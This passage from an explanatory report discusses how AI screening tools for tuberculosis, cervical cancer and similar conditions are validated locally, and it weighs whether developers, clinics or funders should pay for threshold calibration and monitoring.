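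Enriched samples also distort the result. Known patients tend to be sicker than those a screening programme has yet to find, so the tool looks more sensitive than it will be in use. The share of flagged people who have the disease has to be recalculated for the prevalence in the screened population. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, three quarters of the people flagged have the disease if half the sample does, but about one in seven do at a prevalence of 5%. The known patients' images must also come from the clinic's own type of device, which rules out most hospital archives.

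Testers can also save money by checking only some of the people the tool clears. Suppose it flags 150 of 1,000 people, and the clinic tests all 150 and a random 170 of the 850 cleared. It finds 45 cases among the flagged and one among the cleared. Because the clinic tested one in five of the cleared, that one case represents an estimated five, so the estimated sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. But finding one case in 170 is also compatible with anywhere from one to 28 missed cases among the 850, so the sensitivity could be between 62% and 98%. The clinic runs 320 tests instead of 1,000, but learns little more than whether the tool is failing badly.

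Small clinics may also struggle to get ethics approval. The practice in Georgia where Gao and colleagues collected their scans had no affiliated ethics board. A university or health ministry that runs one study for many clinics can get one approval for all of them.

### Why tuberculosis thresholds differ between sites

Tuberculosis programmes have taken local checks further than any others in this area. Their software gives each chest X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100. People whose score is above a set threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacteria's DNA.

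The same threshold gives different results in different places because the X-rays differ. Disease found by screening from a van is usually earlier and milder than disease in people who come to a hospital with a cough. HIV makes cavities in the lung less common, so the signs are fainter. Scars from an old infection can look like a new one. A score of 30 also means different things in different products, and in different versions of the same product.

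Some developers recommend thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* reports that Lunit supplied three thresholds for its product in a study of migrants, from 0.15 for high sensitivity to 0.45 for high specificity on a scale from 0 to 1. Users of Delft Imaging's CAD4TB had to work out their own from local data.

WHO's method for choosing a threshold starts with one setting and one kind of patient, such as a mobile van in a poor urban district. Every eligible person aged 15 or over has an X-ray and gives sputum, whatever the software's score. The programme enters the scores and laboratory results into a free online calculator, along with the population size, the prevalence and the price of a test. For every possible threshold, the calculator shows the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost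 per case found. The programme then picks a threshold it can afford. WHO wants a separate study for each different setting, so a city hospital and a rural screening round need one each.

Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training course, ranks WHO's study as the most demanding of four strategies. The least demanding is "set and forget", which means keeping a threshold from the developer or a published study. The two in between are adjusting the threshold in small steps when something goes wrong and refining it in planned rounds of analysis. The course accepts "set and forget" as a compromise for programmes without resources, though it considers the assumption behind it unlikely to hold. It also notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a programme that has chosen its own threshold must still ask the manufacturer to set it.

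### A threshold for Tondo, Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, used a cheaper method than WHO's in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays from the months before the software arrived. Radiologists had referred 224 of those people, or 35%, so the team looked for the threshold score at which the software would refer the same number. That score was 27, but they started at 25 to be safe.

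Matching a referral rate requires no diagnoses, but it assumes that the radiologists had been referring about the right number of people. It also fit the laboratory's capacity of 30 samples a day, about 35% of the up to 87 people the van screened daily.

After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they found that seven of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive. Raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases, so the team raised it. The developer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340, or 26%.

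At a threshold of 60, CAD4TB would have caught at most 74% of cases in Tondo, whereas the same version caught 88% at that threshold in an earlier comparison cited by the Stop TB Partnership. The true figure for Tondo may be lower, because people with low scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a 2025 Ugandan study, describes the shortage of laboratory results for low scorers as a general obstacle to measuring how well this kind of software performs.

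The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis also fell after the last change, from 4.9% to 4.2%. Missing seven cases in 340 would lower it only to about 4.8%. Chance or a change in who came to the van could explain the rest, but the team cannot rule out that the higher threshold caused more missed cases than they predicted.

The method needed few diagnoses, but it had other costs. The charity sent two staff to the Netherlands for training, bought two extra laboratory machines and hired technicians to run them. A district health office could repeat the calculations more easily than it could pay for the training, machines and technicians.

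### Comparing products before buying

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI products for detecting tuberculosis on the X-rays of 3,901 adults who came to clinics in seven countries with a cough of at least two weeks. With each product set to catch 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also reached WHO's minimum target of 70%.

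Suppose 1,000 such patients come to a clinic and 150 have tuberculosis. Every product finds 135 of them. The best one also flags about 225 people without the disease, and the worst about 587, so the clinic pays for about 360 laboratory tests with the best product and 722 with the worst.

Accuracy varied between countries, and setting a separate threshold for each population reduced the variation. Separate thresholds did not help for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis, probably because the software is poor at distinguishing the sick from the healthy in those groups.

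A local study can also confirm that the developer's threshold is fine. *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB* used an enriched sample from small public clinics in Delhi, with 315 tuberculosis cases among 1,245 adults. qXR, with an AUROC of 0.88, did as well as the radiologist, and its developer's recommended threshold raised sensitivity with little loss of specificity.

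Portable X-ray machines have performed well in at least one test. *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* (2021) reports that radiologists gave a portable machine's images a lower average quality rating than a standard machine's, 3.71 against 3.99, but the software's scores did not differ significantly. However, the portable machine's battery allowed 58% fewer X-rays per charge than the advertised 100.

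### Monitoring after launch

A good result at launch may no longer hold after a software update. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares an old and a new version of the same product on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City.

| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
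| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The new version had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.76, but at the old threshold it would have sent 36% more people for laboratory tests. A new threshold removed the problem. Most of these people had X-rays that a radiologist had already called abnormal, so the specificities are lower than they would be in a screening programme.

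WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results, and to track the share of images it calls abnormal. An update like Lunit's, which raised that share from 58% to 79%, would show up within about 100 patients. A slow decline is much harder to see. If a worn lens cuts sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a clinic where 5% of patients are sick, the share called abnormal falls by only half a percentage point, too little for a clinic to notice.

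Deployers can cover that gap with two cheap checks. They can rerun the tool on the same 50 stored images after each update to detect changes in the software, and photograph the same test object every month to detect changes in the camera. To find missed patients, they still have to test a small random sample of the people the tool clears.

### Cervical images and a model rebuilt for phones

Sometimes local checks are not enough to fix a tool, and the developer has to start again. In many poorer countries, health workers screen for cervical cancer by dabbing the cervix with dilute vinegar and looking for white patches, but the results depend heavily on who is looking. Hu, Bell and colleagues trained a model on archived photographs from 9,406 women in Guanacaste, Costa Rica, for *An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images for Cancer Screening* (2019).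 Its AUROC for finding precancer and cancer was 0.91, against 0.71 for conventional smear tests.

Staff had taken those photographs in the 1990s with a special fixed-focus film camera that clinics no longer use. The model did not carry over to phone images, so researchers trained new ones. *A demonstration of automated visual evaluation of cervical images taken with a smartphone camera* (Xue, Novetsky and colleagues, 2020) used 7,587 images from 3,221 women and reported AUROCs above 0.90. But the researchers had already removed poor images, and the reference standard was mostly the opinion of specialists who looked at the same pictures, so the AUROCs are weak evidence of how many precancers a clinic would find.

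Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, then found that a new camera reduced a newer model's performance more than a new country did. The model did well on images from a new place without retraining, but it needed training on images from a new device to work well on that device. The gain levelled off as they added more images. If this holds for other tools, one good study of a cheap device could serve clinics in several countries, and it makes little sense for each clinic to pay for its own.

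### Who checks now

The best figures on who runs local checks come from the United States. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

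The survey relied on the hospitals' own answers, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at a report. Most of the models probably used health records, not images. Still, if four in ten US hospitals that use such models do not check them, a rural clinic with one nurse is unlikely to check theirs.

The evidence from poorer countries is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) describes choosing a threshold as still challenging and suggests using data from national tuberculosis surveys, which governments have already paid for. In an interview for *Designing AI for Real-World Healthcare* (Allerton, 2026), Holly Seale, an infectious disease researcher who works in rural Bangladesh, called local validation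 essential but "often resource-intensive and overlooked".

### The case for making developers pay

The developer knows how the model works, holds the original test data and is often the only party that can change the threshold. It also sells to many clinics, so it can spread the cost of testing. If 200 clinics each ran the full study, they would spend about $7.2 million in total on laboratory tests alone. If the developer ran one study on the device they all use, the tests would cost about $180 per clinic. The developer also knows when the software has changed. Codlin and colleagues complain that tuberculosis programmes have had to discover changes in accuracy for themselves.

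A developer cannot foresee every camera, though, and may respond to a broad duty to test by supporting fewer devices, which leaves poorer clinics worse off. It also has a reason to choose tests that make its product look good, and it passes the cost of testing on to buyers. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US health policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues that outside certification could cost too much for rural providers and widen the gap between rich and poor health systems.

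Paragon proposes a voluntary check in which software compares each patient's image with the developer's training and test images and warns the doctor if it is an outlier. This would suit a clinic that occasionally takes a bad photograph. A clinic with an unlisted camera might get the warning for every patient and still not know whether the AI's answers were wrong. The developer would also have to build the check, so it is useful alongside testing but a poor substitute for it.

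### The case for making deployers pay

Only the deployer knows which camera is in the room, how dark the room is and who holds the probe. It decides whether to use the tool on patients and can stop using it the day a problem appears. A developer's study of the right camera model will not show that the deployer's own camera has a cracked lens. A deployer that pays for some of the checking also has a reason to read the specification before it buys.

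The objection to a general duty to test is that a small clinic cannot do most of the work. It sees too few sick people, usually has no statistician and cannot repair the model. The American survey suggests that such a duty would mainly separate hospitals that can afford to comply from those that can't. The poorest clinics would either give up useful tools or sign a form saying they had done the checks when they had not. A fair duty on deployers can require only what a nurse can do with a tally sheet.

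### The case for making funders or the state pay

A health ministry or an aid agency can pool testing by running one study across 20 clinics, keeping the test images secret so that developers cannot train on them, and sharing the result with everyone. WHO has done this for tuberculosis software. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that the Geneva foundation FIND assessed developers' products on an independent platform and that WHO then approved six. Buyers who use the Global Drug Facility, the Stop TB Partnership's purchasing service, also get one calibration by the manufacturer on up to 200 local X-rays, half of them with tuberculosis. If the software detects 90 of 100 tuberculosis cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 83% to 94%, but the calibration is still a large improvement for a programme that would otherwise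 install the software and never check it.

Public money can also pay for the images. Brazil's science ministry supported Bezerra and colleagues' skin app, which asks staff to retake poor photographs on the spot and records the model of each phone. Networks trained on those local photographs and a filtered public collection were right on 85% of the hospital's images, compared with 50% for networks trained on the public collection alone.

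But pooled checking is slow. WHO first recommended tuberculosis software in 2021, after evaluating three products, and by the time it approved the six in 2025, all three had newer versions. A central test also cannot cover each clinic's machine. Funders have little reason to volunteer, because a donor can count the cameras it buys but not the errors it prevents, and each donor can hope that another will pay for the study.

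### A proposed division

The table is a proposal, and no law or guideline divides the work this way. It is based on the judgements that each task should go to the party that can do it with the least extra effort, and that the party whose choice made the task necessary should pay for it, unless that party is too poor.

| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on the cheap devices most common among its intended users, and publish accuracy and rejection rates for each | Developer | Developer |
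| Compare the clinic's equipment with the specification | Deployer | Deployer |
| Count rejections and flagged patients among the first 100 | Deployer | Deployer, with free use of the tool during the test |
| Record the same people on the listed and the local device | Deployer records, developer analyses | Whoever chose the unlisted device |
| Measure sensitivity and set the local threshold | A university or health ministry, across many clinics | Funder or state |
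| Announce updates and rerun stored images before releasing them | Developer | Developer |
| Track rejections and flagged patients each month | Deployer | Deployer |
| Test a random few of the people the tool clears | District health service | Funder or state |

The most debatable entry is the paired recording. If a donor supplied the unlisted camera, the donor should pay for the recording, and a grant that covers both cameras and software could withhold the software money until the result is in. If the clinic already owned the camera, under the rule the clinic would pay, but it probably bought the only camera it could afford, so the funder should pay instead. If many customers own the same camera, the developer should have tested it anyway as a common device.

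A voice service needs a different arrangement because farmers choose their own phones. The deployer can collect recordings from real callers, with their consent, and the funder can pay for transcription. The developer should then report errors on important words, such as crops and doses, separately for cheap phones.

Paying for the sensitivity study means reaching fewer clinics. If equipping a clinic costs $2,000, the $36,000 laboratory bill would equip 18 more. That is a reasonable price for a programme of 200 clinics to learn whether the tool works in any of them, but the funder of a ten-clinic programme should instead choose an enriched sample or the smaller study with a margin of 10 points.

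Some clinics will find nobody to pay for any study. They can still do the free checks and use the tool only to add referrals, so that a patient the nurse is worried about goes to the specialist whatever the tool's result. This gives up most of the saving in specialists' time, and it helps only if there are enough referral places for the extra patients. But a patient the tool misses is no worse off than without the tool, unless the nurse starts to trust its all-clear over her own judgement.
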